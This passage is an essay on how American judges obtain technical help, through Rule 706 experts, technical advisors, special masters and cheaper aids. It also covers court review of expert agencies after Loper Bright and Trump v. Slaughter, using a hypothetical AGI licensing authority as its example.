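# Court-appointed experts, special masters and the science court: technical help for judges

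## Technical disputes in court and how judges review expert agencies

Judges appoint experts, technical advisors and special masters when a case depends on science, engineering or another specialism that they cannot check alone. Federal judges in the United States have long needed such help, because nearly all of them are generalists who hear cases of every kind, from drug patents to bank robberies, and usually have no scientific training.

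American lawyers discuss four kinds of technical help for judges. A federal court can appoint an expert witness under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and both sides may question this Rule 706 expert. A technical advisor explains technical matters to the judge, usually in private, and gives no evidence. A special master, appointed under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure or a particular statute, does part of the court's own work, such as hearing evidence on a technical point, and reports on it to the judge. In a science court, scientists would argue opposite sides of a factual dispute before a panel of other scientists. Proponents first put the idea forward in 1967, but no government has set up such a court.

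Courts developed these devices mainly for trials. It is much less clear that they could help a court review a government agency that knows far more about its subject than any judge does. An extreme case would be an AGI authority, an agency with its own technical staff that licensed or ran the most capable AI systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that could do most intellectual work about as well as people can. No such agency is known to exist, so its powers and governing statute are hypothetical. If it refused a company a licence because its staff's tests showed a model to be dangerous, and the company sued, the judge would face an expertise gap, the difference between what the agency's specialists know about a decision and what the judge can understand and test.

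### How a trial court learns technical facts

In an ordinary American trial, the parties supply the technical knowledge. Each side hires a party expert, who writes a report, answers the opposing lawyers' questions under oath before the trial, and then testifies in court. The main test of this testimony is cross-examination, in which the opposing lawyer, advised by a rival expert, looks for weaknesses such as untested assumptions, discarded data or a large fee. The judge or jury then decides whom to believe, and the judge is not expected to investigate independently.

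Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as the Supreme Court interpreted it in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug caused birth defects, the trial judge must exclude expert evidence that rests on unreliable methods. The Court suggested considering whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique errs, and how widely the field accepts it. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, wrote that he did not know what it meant to call a theory falsifiable and suspected that some trial judges would not know either. Even a judge who does know may find that two experts used respectable methods and reached opposite conclusions. Both then testify, and the judge or jury must still choose between them.

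### What changes when the opponent is an agency

When a company challenges an agency's decision, the court normally reads the administrative record and hears the lawyers argue about it, without a trial, witnesses or new evidence. The record is the set of documents the agency had when it decided. In a licensing case, it contains the application, the test results, the objections and the agency's stated reasons. Many such challenges begin before three judges of a court of appeals instead of in a trial court.

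The Supreme Court's leading decision on the point, *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), concerned a motorway through a park in Memphis. The lower courts had upheld the route based on affidavits that officials wrote for the lawsuit. The justices rejected these as after-the-fact justifications and sent the case back for review on the full record. Under the decision, a court may still require officials to explain themselves if the record is too bare to show why they acted or if a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith, but judges seldom do so. Courts are generally limited to the record because Congress gave the decision to the agency. A court that gathered its own evidence and weighed it afresh would be conducting de novo review, which gives no deference to the agency, and would in effect be making the decision itself.

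In technical disputes, the rule means that the refused company's experts must get their criticism into the record before the agency decides, and nobody cross-examines the agency's scientists in front of the judges. A Rule 706 expert's whole function is to give evidence, so such an expert has no obvious place in these cases. Some scholars have therefore proposed special arrangements for experts in appeals courts.

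### Three kinds of question, three tests

How closely a court reviews an agency's decision depends on the type of question. For example, a statute might let the AGI authority refuse a licence to any "system" posing an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties. A company could argue that its model, a modified copy of one already licensed, is not a new "system", which is a question about the meaning of the statute. It could deny that the model would help a novice make a pathogen, which is a question of fact and also of prediction, because nobody has yet tried to make one with it. Or it could accept the estimate of danger and argue that the medical benefits outweigh it, which is a question of policy.

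On the meaning of the statute the court now decides for itself.

Courts defer to agencies on findings of fact. Where the agency has held a formal hearing, the court asks whether substantial evidence supports the finding, meaning only as much as a reasonable person could accept as adequate. Otherwise, it applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, which asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its choice rationally. In practice, judges treat the two tests as much the same when reviewing evidence. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's working assumption that nuclear waste, once in permanent storage, would release nothing harmful, although the Commission admitted to uncertainty. The Court held that judges must generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions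 at the frontiers of science within its own field. Most of an AGI authority's findings about an untried model would be predictions of this kind.

Courts also review policy choices under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, which the federal road-safety agency failed in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts, reasoning that manufacturers would install belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, an omission the justices could recognize without knowing any engineering. An agency also fails the test if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or if its explanation contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be attributed to expert judgment.

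Judges can have trouble detecting defects in an agency's technical reasoning. Suppose an agency's test questions had leaked into an AI model's training data, so that the model's scores meant little. A judge would probably miss this unless someone had pointed it out in the record, and even then might not be able to tell a good objection from a bad one. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that courts that do review the substance of agency decisions often ask only whether the agency's answer is plausible, not whether it is correct.

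### From *Chevron* to *Loper Bright*

For forty years, courts also deferred to agencies on many questions of law. *Chevron U.S.A. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) arose from the Clean Air Act, which required companies to get permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole factory as one source, as if a bubble covered it, so a company could install dirtier equipment without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld this reading using a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question, and if so applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have chosen a different one or the agency had changed its mind. The justices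 based this deference on agencies' expertise and on their political accountability, since they answer to an elected President. According to Caputo, Justice Stevens, who wrote the opinion, admitted during the Court's deliberations that when he got so confused, he went with the agency.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three in a dispute over a federal fisheries rule. Chief Justice Roberts based the decision on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them. Section 706 of the Act requires the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law" and does not direct it to defer to the agency on them. The court must therefore find the single best reading of a statute, even an ambiguous one. Judges may draw on the agency's view, especially where it rests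 on facts within the agency's expertise, but need not accept it. Earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedents.

Two things that matter for a technical agency survived. The first is deference on facts and policy. Congress wrote it into the same Section 706, and Roberts used this to support his argument, because the section prescribes no such deference on questions of law. The second is delegated discretion. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left the choice to the agency, by telling it to define a term, letting it fill in the details of a scheme, or using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". One of the opinion's examples is a nuclear-safety law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as defined by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations. The court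 then only determines the limits of the agency's power and checks that the agency reasoned its way to a decision within them. Congress could write an AGI statute in the same form.

Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the ruling would give judges scientific decisions by labeling them legal ones. She drew examples from real cases, such as whether a chain of amino acids must have a specific, defined sequence to count as a "protein" under the drug laws, and whether Washington State's gray squirrels are a "distinct" population if they live apart from other western gray squirrels but hardly differ from them genetically. She listed subjects on which courts would now play a commanding role, including climate change, health care, finance and transport, and asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" That was her only mention of AI, which she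 used as an example of a field that Congress will regulate with laws that leave gaps.

The majority answered that courts had handled technical statutes without trouble before 1984 and would still have the agency's experience to draw on. Justice Gorsuch added that the Court itself had resolved highly complex statutory cases since 2016 without relying on *Chevron*. That is a fair point about the Supreme Court, which takes few cases and has excellent lawyers in all of them, but it is weaker as a claim about the whole judiciary, because the lower courts kept using *Chevron* until it was overruled. I think Kagan's better argument is about the border between law and fact. A court often settles what a word means by deciding whether it covers a particular thing, and if that thing is a squirrel population or a neural network, the legal question includes a scientific one.

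Early figures from the lower courts suggest a moderate drop in how often judges accept an agency's reading of a statute. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, counted 91 cases from the first fourteen months after the ruling. Judges accepted the agency's reading in 52, or 57 percent, while studies of *Chevron* cases had found rates above 70 percent. The rate varied widely with how the court read the statute. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court found that Congress had delegated discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which it found the statute unambiguous. They won 27 of the 49 cases decided by the court's own best reading of an ambiguous term.

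The study comes from an advocacy group, the Center for Progressive Reform, and it counts a win whenever the judges agreed with the agency on the statute, even if they struck the rule down for another reason. The categories also depend partly on the results, since a judge inclined to side with the agency can do so by finding that Congress delegated the choice. Still, 16 out of 18 suggests that the wording of an AGI authority's statute would matter a good deal to how its decisions fared in court.

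### *Seven County* and deference on technical judgments

On factual questions, the Supreme Court has since moved, if anything, towards more deference. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned a planned 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, environmental groups and a Colorado county argued that the Surface Transportation Board had not looked hard enough at the railway's effects before approving it, and the appeals court agreed that the Board should have studied other projects upstream and downstream of the railway. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none, holding that agencies are due "substantial deference" when they decide what an environmental impact statement should cover and how much detail it needs.

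The ruling's reach is uncertain. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), a commentary published about five weeks later, says that it may have clarified the standard of review, modified it or announced a new one. The holding concerns the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not dictate their decisions. A licensing statute would set conditions that an applicant must meet, and a court could not treat those as merely procedural. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records a separate concurrence by Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, so the reasoning was not unanimous. Still, the ruling is a fairly plain signal that judges who have just taken back the interpretation of statutes do not wish to take over technical assessments as well.

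### Who controls the experts

Judges who defer to an expert agency assume that its decisions reflect its experts' judgment. Congress long tried to ensure this by putting some agencies under commissions whose members the President could dismiss only for cause. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, without alleging the inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance that the statute required. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this limit on dismissal violated the separation of powers. It also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the President must be able to remove at will officers who use the President's executive power.

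An AGI authority that issued licences would almost certainly fall under the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court counted making binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies in the government's name as executive power. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects most commissions with such powers to lose their protection against removal. A body that only investigated and advised might not fall under the ruling, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. The Court also left aside specialist tribunals such as the Tax Court, and the Federal Reserve, whose history goes back to the early national banks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. Bomboy (2026), in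 *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. Under either reading, a new AI regulator has no history like the Federal Reserve's to invoke.

The Court did not address the protection of lower-ranking officers either, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the reasoning may have implications for civil servants. For an AGI authority, this could matter more than protection for its chair, because civil servants would run the tests.

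The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the ruling would disrupt agencies Congress had built to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise. Gorsuch, concurring, doubted that such expertise had ever governed their decisions. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, seems to have owed his post to party loyalty, and the rule that he could be dismissed only for cause protected him just as well as it would have protected a scientist.

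*Slaughter* was about dismissal, not judicial review, so its consequences for judges have to be inferred. If the President can dismiss the head of an AGI authority for refusing a licence that the President wants granted, or for granting one to a company that the President dislikes, the authority has one fewer internal safeguard against political decisions presented as technical ones, and courts have to do more of the checking. The majority would reply that a President who controls the agency is answerable for it, and that voters can do the checking. Elections seem a slow remedy for a decision on a single licence, particularly when the evidence is secret or few people can understand it.

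Arbitrary-and-capricious review would catch a refusal with no reasons or absurd ones. It would be less effective against a competent-looking technical file that staff had written to support a conclusion already reached, because the judge would have only that file and the challenger's objections to consider. Congress could help by requiring certain procedures, a power the Supreme Court has not called into question. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorums and supermajority votes, though these would make it harder for an agency to act quickly or at all.

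## Deciding whether a judge needs outside technical help

Appointing an expert costs money, delays the case and gives some influence over the result to a person neither side chose. A judge therefore first has to decide whether the ordinary process is good enough, with each side explaining its position and attacking the other's. Federal judges usually decide that it is. In an early survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research and training body, about four in five judges had never appointed an expert. Whether they are right depends partly on how much of the science they can understand without an expert's help.

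### What judges know about science

The best-known evidence is a telephone survey of a representative random sample of 400 state judges. In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) asked the judges how they would apply each of the four considerations in *Daubert*, then assessed whether their answers showed that they understood it. Only about one judge in twenty clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong, and about as few understood error rate. Roughly seven in ten understood peer review, and roughly eight in ten understood general acceptance.

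But these figures cover state judges, some of whom worked in states that had not adopted *Daubert*, and a judge who answers badly on the telephone may do better with a brief and a week to think. Meixner and Diamond (2014), in *The Hidden Daubert Factor*, noted that earlier studies had found judges struggling with error rates and seldom using them. Their own reading of court opinions was more encouraging, because judges who gave no numerical error rate often looked closely at the flaws in a method that would produce errors.

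The survey is also a quarter-century old, and nobody seems to have repeated it on a new national sample. Good figures on judges' scientific training are scarce too. Law360's *Judges' Lack Of STEM Skills Scrutinized Post-Loper Bright* describes experts' concern that federal judges lack scientific backgrounds. The main exception is the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, where several judges have had degrees in science or engineering.

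Judges seem to cope with technical evidence by relying on other people's judgments of it. The Federal Judicial Center reviewed studies of published opinions, which suggested that even after *Daubert*, judges relied more on general acceptance than on the newer criteria. This is sensible where a field has had decades to reach a view, but it helps much less with a safety test invented last year for an AI model released last month.

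Sometimes a judge can expose a weakness in expert testimony by asking the right question, without a court-appointed statistician. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) quotes a judge who asked a forensic witness for his method's error rate. The witness answered that it was zero, because every case in which he had testified had ended in a conviction.

### Judge Wald and the coal plants

Patricia Wald, who sat on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave the fullest description of a generalist judge working through a technical record. Ginsburg, a judge of the same court, quotes her account at length in *Appellate Courts and Independent Experts* (2010). He reports that in 2007 the court heard about two-thirds of all appeals from the federal environmental, communications and energy regulators.

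The case, *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's limits on pollution from new coal-fired power plants. One issue was whether the plants could in practice remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide. The court received a record of several thousand pages, twelve volumes of appendices, 800 pages of briefs and the agency's explanation, 45 pages of single-spaced print in three columns. Neither Wald nor her law clerk on the case had any technical background in pollution equipment or coal mining. They spent what she called endless hours on designs for smoke-cleaning devices and agonized over statistical projections. They also found several mathematical mistakes in the agency's reasoning. When the court asked the agency for a "brief memorandum" on how much the performance of one plant's equipment varied, it received about 150 pages. Wald wrote that at times she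 and her clerk felt "overwhelmed and insecure". The court upheld the limits.

Two determined lawyers therefore caught errors that the agency's own specialists had missed. But arithmetic is the easiest part of a technical file for an outsider to check, and Wald could not know what else an engineer would have noticed. Her account doesn't show whether an engineer's help would have changed the result, but it does show that a reviewing court can put a technical question to the agency itself. That is cheaper than finding an expert, but it leaves the judge with another long document by the same specialists.

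### The wrong gas in *Ohio v. EPA*

On 27 June 2024 the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, suspended a federal plan to reduce air pollution that drifts between states. The plan limited nitrogen oxides, which come from power plants and factories and help to form ozone. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion repeatedly called them nitrous oxide, which is laughing gas. The Court later corrected the opinion. The New Republic's *This Is Why the Supreme Court Shouldn't Try to Do the EPA's Job* points out that the justices circulate drafts several times before release, and that neither they nor their clerks seem to have noticed the error. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Ohio, et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency, et al* (2024), a law firm's summary of the ruling, makes the same mistake, saying that the agency wanted to control nitrous oxide.

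The Court overruled *Chevron* the next day, and critics treated the mistake as a preview of judges taking over from scientists. A lawyer's commentary on JD Supra objected that they were confusing scientific judgments, on which courts must still defer to agencies, with reading ambiguous statutes, which does not usually take scientific expertise. The mistake does show that nobody who read the drafts knew the subject well enough to notice the wrong word. We can infer little from it about the decision, which did not depend on the chemistry.

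The decision depended instead on how the agency had calculated which pollution controls gave good value for money. It had designed the plan for 23 states, but courts had since blocked it in about half of them, and the challengers said that the best controls might differ for the smaller group. Gorsuch wrote that the agency might have had an answer, but "if there is an explanation, it does not appear in the final rule" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Ohio v. EPA*, 2024). Justice Barrett, dissenting, replied that the number of states made no difference because the agency had set its limits using national data on each industry. In her view, the alleged error "likely had no impact on the plan" (quoted in Howe's *Supreme Court blocks EPA's 'Good Neighbor' air pollution rule*, 2024).

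Someone able to rerun the agency's figures for the smaller group of states could have told the justices which side was right about the effect. But this would not have met the majority's objection, because reasons supplied after the agency's decision do not count. A judge reviewing an agency's decision can therefore badly need technical help and still be unable to use the answer.

### Cheaper aids

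Much of what a judge lacks is vocabulary, which the parties can supply. In a tutorial, their lawyers or experts teach the judge the basics of the field, usually with both sides present, before anyone argues about the disputed points. Judges in patent cases often hold tutorials, and the appeals court in the Microsoft antitrust case proposed one for itself. In *Experts in the Courthouse*, a 2005 lecture, Kaplan, a federal trial judge in New York, said that a tutorial often works better than piecing the basics together from opposing experts' reports, but that it offers no continuing guidance as new questions come up during the case. A tutorial is enough when the two sides agree on the fundamentals, such as how a filter on an AI model's answers works, and disagree only about what follows from them.

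Party experts are less useful when each one testifies alone. Kaplan cited a study in which 84 percent of lawyers said how adamantly an expert supported their position was important when choosing one. In the same study, 64 percent of experts thought being willing to draw firm conclusions helped them get hired. Opposing experts chosen this way will seem to disagree more than they do.

Australian courts developed a remedy, concurrent expert evidence, which lawyers also call hot-tubbing. The experts meet before the hearing and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree on. They then give evidence side by side, and the judge takes them through the statement, asking each to respond to the other. Experts may also question one another directly. The method works best when a hidden difference in assumptions explains the conflict. For example, one expert may call a model dangerous after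 testing it without its safety filters, while the other tested it with them. Cross-examination could take a day to reveal this, but the experts can do it in a few minutes. The method is weaker when one expert is a better talker. Each expert also still works for the side that pays them.

Judges can resolve some disagreements without technical training, by patiently comparing documents. Kaplan described a radiologist who had given evidence in mass lawsuits over lung disease. A federal judge in Texas found that the radiologist had attributed the condition of 1,807 people to asbestos and ruled out silica dust, and had later, in lawsuits over silica, found signs of silica disease in the same people.

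An appeals court cannot normally hear witnesses, but it can read amicus briefs from people or organizations that are not parties to the case. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court cited briefs from scientific bodies on how science works. Such briefs are useful for explaining settled knowledge, or for warning the court about a technical consequence of its ruling that neither side mentioned. They are a poor way to settle a disputed fact, because the people who file them often have an interest in the result and are not cross-examined, and a brief in an agency case cannot properly add new evidence to the administrative record.

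### The judges' reference manual

Koehler (2018) argued that the questions *Daubert* puts to judges are fundamentally scientific, so judges should look to the wider scientific community for guidance. The most convenient source is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine publish together. The latest edition, the fourth, has 1,700 pages on subjects ranging from toxicology to eyewitness identification (Zraick, 2026). Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, said she read the manual "to supplement, and sometimes to supplant, what the lawyers were telling me" (*Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges*, Eos, 2026).

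Dechert's *New Manual On Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap For Courts* (2026) reports that the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* appeared on 31 December 2025 with new chapters on computer science, artificial intelligence and climate science. An AI chapter can give a judge the general ideas needed to follow an argument, but it cannot settle whether a particular company's test was sound. It will also age quickly. The previous edition came out in 2011, and an AI chapter that had to last fourteen years would be badly out of date for most of that time.

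The climate chapter stayed in the judiciary's version of the manual for five weeks. Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide* (2026) reports that 27 Republican state attorneys general demanded the chapter's withdrawal on 29 January 2026, and that 22 of them also urged Congress to investigate the Center and perhaps cut off its funding. The piece defends the chapter, and the law school houses the chapter authors' climate center. The Center's director replied on 6 February that the Center had omitted the chapter, in a letter that Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) describes as one sentence long. She did not report finding any errors in the chapter. Twenty-eight of the manual's other authors protested in an open letter, quoted in Earth.Org's *Political Attack* (2026), that judges had lost a tool for evaluating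 "sometimes cherry-picked literature" and paid witnesses.

The National Academy of Sciences at first refused to remove the chapter from its website, and told the attorneys general so on 26 February, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Letter to Agencies re: NASEM* (2026). It took the chapter down on 7 August. The Academy's *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announced an independent review of how the chapter was written, and said that the validity of climate science was not at issue. By then, President Trump had called the Academy's climate guidance fraudulent, according to Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges' manual* (2026). Republicans in Congress expressed concern that the review would be a whitewash in the House Oversight Committee's *Follow up Letter to NAS President Shubin* (2026).

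The strongest complaint concerns Michael Burger, who directs a climate law center at Columbia University and also works with a law firm that represents cities suing oil companies. *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026) sets out emails that House Republicans obtained and published. They show that the Academies invited Burger to write the chapter in 2022, and that the committee overseeing the manual decided in March 2023 that his lawsuits made this inadvisable. The next day Burger told the two remaining authors, both colleagues from his center, that he would keep contributing "behind the scenes", and a draft with his edits followed in April. Pielke, a longstanding critic of how climate research reaches courts, calls this ghost authorship. Jessica Wentz, one of the two remaining authors, had earlier written that Burger wrote none of the text, and that she and her co-author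 wrote the passages adapted from an article the three had published together.

The emails are good evidence that the safeguard against a conflict of interest failed, but not that the chapter's account of the greenhouse effect was wrong. Its authors say that scientists and judges reviewed it like every other chapter. The narrower dispute is over how confidently scientists can trace particular damage to particular polluters, a difficulty the oversight committee had warned the authors to make clear. Correcting the pages on that question, with reasons, would have served judges better than removing all 90 pages. House Republicans have kept up the pressure. The House Judiciary Committee's *A Climate of Bias* (2026) announced a hearing on environmentalists' influence over judges for 19 November, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Federal Scientist Shared Draft Climate Lesson For Judges With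 Lawyer* (2026) reports that the committee moved it to 1 December.

Nobody has campaigned against the AI chapter in the same way. If licences worth billions of dollars depended on what judges believed about AI testing, companies and officials would have good reason to examine who wrote it.

### A test for going further

A judge has good reason to seek outside help when the experts disagree, the judge still cannot tell why after trying the cheaper aids, the disputed point decides the case, and a neutral person could say something about it that others can check. If any of these conditions is missing, the help is probably not worth its cost.

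Suppose an AGI authority refuses a licence because, in its tests, novices who used a model planned a dangerous experiment better than novices who did not. The company's experts say the tests show nothing. If the authority would have refused anyway because the company's security was poor, the judge need not resolve the dispute. If the experts disagree because one side tested the model with its filters on, the judge can find that out without an outsider, and the statute may settle which version counts. But if they disagree about whether the difference between the groups could be chance, a neutral statistician can redo the calculation from the data, and both sides can check the work. If the question is whether next year's version would be dangerous, a neutral expert could offer only another opinion, and the judge would do better to ask how well the authority had explained its own.

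Judges who need technical help may not recognize their own confusion. Most of the judges Gatowski and colleagues interviewed approved of their role as gatekeepers of scientific evidence, but few could explain two of the ideas it depends on. As a precaution, the judge can write a page in ordinary English on what the experts disagree about and why, and send it to both sides for comment before ruling. If the judge can't understand the parties' corrections, the cheaper forms of help have not worked.

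## Appointing an expert witness under Rule 706

Federal judges could appoint their own expert witnesses before Rule 706 took effect in 1975, but the rule gave them a set procedure for doing so. The committee that drafted it complained that lawyers shopped for experts, that some experts were venal, and that many reputable ones stayed away from lawsuits. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), in which an electrician blamed chemicals at work for his lung cancer, Justice Breyer encouraged judges to use neutral experts in a concurrence that no other justice joined. He thought that with such help, the duty to screen scientific evidence under *Daubert* would not prove "inordinately difficult to implement". In *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, Sidak (2013) quotes the concurrence to support his own case for the rule, which draws on his experience as a court-appointed economist.

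For the Federal Judicial Center study *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993) interviewed 68 judges who had used Rule 706 and asked what they did at each step.

### Choosing the expert

The process normally starts with an order to show cause, which requires the parties to explain why the court should not appoint an expert. Either side can request the order, or the judge can issue it without a request. The judge may invite nominations or name a candidate at once. Willging's earlier report, also called *Court-Appointed Experts* (1986), describes a New Jersey judge who named his expert in the order and told both sides to propose directions for the study by a fixed date. Naming the expert in the order is quicker, but the parties may feel that the judge has already decided.

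The idea of appointing an expert usually comes from the judge. Of the 61 judges who told Cecil and Willging where the idea came from, 54 said they had raised it themselves. A party formally objected in 16 of 68 cases, sometimes by petitioning an appeals court, but no objector persuaded a court that the judge lacked the authority to make the appointment. Informal resistance probably works better. Some judges dropped the idea when the lawyers disliked it, and the figures do not include those cases.

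Judges may also refuse to appoint an expert. In *Fugitt v. Jones* (1977), a prisoner asked for a doctor to help prepare her case, and the trial court said it could find no authority to grant the request. The appeals court sent the case back on other grounds and suggested that the trial court consider Rule 706.

A judge may appoint anyone who consents to serve, whether or not the parties agree. A local rule in Kansas once required judges to appoint any expert the parties agreed on, which gave the two sides a reason to agree but took the choice away from the judge when they did. Judges can instead ask each side for a list and pick a name that appears on both, or get a list from a professional body and let each side strike names from it.

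In 41 of the 66 appointments in Cecil and Willging's study, the judge chose the expert without suggestions from the parties. In 29 of those, the judge relied on personal or professional contacts. Some appointed friends or former law clerks, and one asked his wife, who worked in the field, to suggest candidates. In nine others, the judge asked an institution, usually a nearby medical school or association. Cecil and Willging found no sign that the informal choices had done harm, but they doubted that a judge's acquaintances would reliably be neutral, or even well informed. Personal contacts are also unlikely to help a judge who needs an expert in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, since few judges will know one.

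Finding a willing expert can take some persuasion. One judge talked at length with a candidate in chambers to convince him to accept. Another, who had left the appointment late, found only one of the possible experts available. Candidates should know that the side harmed by their report may question them under oath, possibly for days.

Of 52 appointments, judges made 31 well before trial, usually after the parties had finished exchanging evidence. They made the other 21 just before or during the trial, and 20 of these were in cases the judge was deciding without a jury. A judge sitting alone can adjourn for a month while an expert works, but cannot easily do so when there is a jury.

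In one case, eminent experts contradicted each other throughout the trial about whether the site of a planned school for children with several disabilities lay on an earthquake fault. The judge could have ruled that the objectors had not proved their case, but this seemed unfair to him because the other side had refused access for tests that might have proved it. He reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered them, they ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed the building to go ahead. The expert's main contribution was to tell the judge which tests would settle the argument. A judge deciding whether an AI model is dangerous might find such advice more useful than a third opinion on the danger itself.

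### Instructing and questioning the expert

The judge must tell the expert what to do, either in writing, with a copy filed at the court, or at a conference that the parties can attend. A written order leaves a record. At a conference, the parties can argue about the wording of the questions, and if they bring their own experts, they may resolve some of their disagreements.

The judge must also decide whether the expert should explain the evidence or give an opinion on the disputed point. One judge wanted the expert only to teach him the language of computing and to stay out of the substance of the dispute. Another told the expert to say whether the device in the case infringed the patent. Limiting the expert to explanation leaves the decision with the judge, but an opinion may be the only useful help if the judge could not reach an answer even after a good explanation.

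An expert may use a word that also has a legal meaning. In *Pennwalt v. Durand-Wayland* (1987), a court-appointed expert testified that two machines were "functionally equivalent". The patent owner argued that this proved infringement, because patent law has a doctrine of equivalents. The appeals court replied that he was a technical expert and had not applied the legal test. The same confusion could easily arise under a statute that barred AI systems posing an "unreasonable risk". The judge would do better to ask the expert how much a model improved novices' results in a test and how certain that measurement was, and then decide whether the risk is unreasonable.

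Rule 706 does not cover private conversations between judge and expert, and the judicial code of conduct discourages them. Even so, more than half of the judges who answered the question had spoken to their expert without the parties present, though about half of those kept to practical matters such as the expert's availability. One judge told the parties he would have dinner with the expert on the eve of trial, invited them to join, and said nobody was to discuss the case. Another avoided private contact and regretted it, because he had needed one-to-one teaching. A judge who wants private teaching needs a technical advisor more than a witness.

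The expert must tell the parties the findings, usually in a written report. Writing it before reading the parties' reports gives the judge an independent view, while reading them first lets the expert address their arguments. Three judges with experience of several appointments got both benefits by asking for a preliminary report and letting the expert revise it later. In *Leesona v. Varta Batteries* (1981), the judge had the expert sit through the other witnesses' testimony and then speak last.

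Any party's lawyers may depose the expert, which means questioning the expert under oath before trial, but this happened in only about one case in four. The experts testified in court in about half the cases. Either side may cross-examine an expert who testifies, including the side that called the expert. Judges sitting without a jury usually asked questions themselves, while in jury trials they mostly left the questioning to the lawyers. The exception was a judge who heard a series of asbestos cases and asked each expert how they had prepared, whether they had an opinion on the plaintiff's illness, and what it was. The side that disliked the answer then cross-examined. None of the judges recalled an expert being ruffled, so the questioning may not have been very searching.

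### Payment and the jury

In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert in whatever shares the judge sets, and the loser normally reimburses the winner. Public money is available in criminal cases and when the government takes private property. Most judges split the bill equally at first. Some have had the parties pay regularly into an account, which protects the expert in a long case. Leaving payment until the end is risky if one side is poor, because the expert may be paid only if that side wins.

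A judge can order the richer party to pay everything but seldom does. Cecil and Willging found only six appointments in cases with a party too poor to pay. In the most difficult one, a family said that toxic chemicals had made them ill, and the defendant eventually agreed to cover the cost. One judge called paying for testimony that harms your own case "a bitter pill". Several judges appointed experts only if both sides consented, because they were afraid of hiring someone they could not pay. Paying the expert would be one of the smaller problems in a lawsuit between a large AI company and a government authority.

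The judge also decides whether to tell the jury who appointed the expert. The source of an expert's pay is relevant to the expert's credibility, and one judge found that the prospect of disclosure encouraged settlement. But jurors may mistake the expert's opinion for the court's own, and one federal court worried that disclosure could turn a trial by jury into "a trial by witness". Jurors learned of the appointment in six of the seven jury trials that judges described in detail. Two judges would have kept the appointment from jurors by letting the side that liked the report call the expert and forbidding the lawyers to mention who made the appointment.

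Sidak describes a compromise in *Monolithic Power Systems v. O2 Micro* (2009). The trial judge told the jury that the expert was independent, but that it should not give his opinion extra weight for that reason. The appeals court approved, noting that the parties had helped choose the expert and could call their own experts to challenge his testimony. Experiments with mock jurors have not shown the automatic deference to court-appointed experts that many lawyers fear. Jury deference would rarely matter to an AGI authority, because judges review agency decisions without juries.

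### How many judges have used the rule

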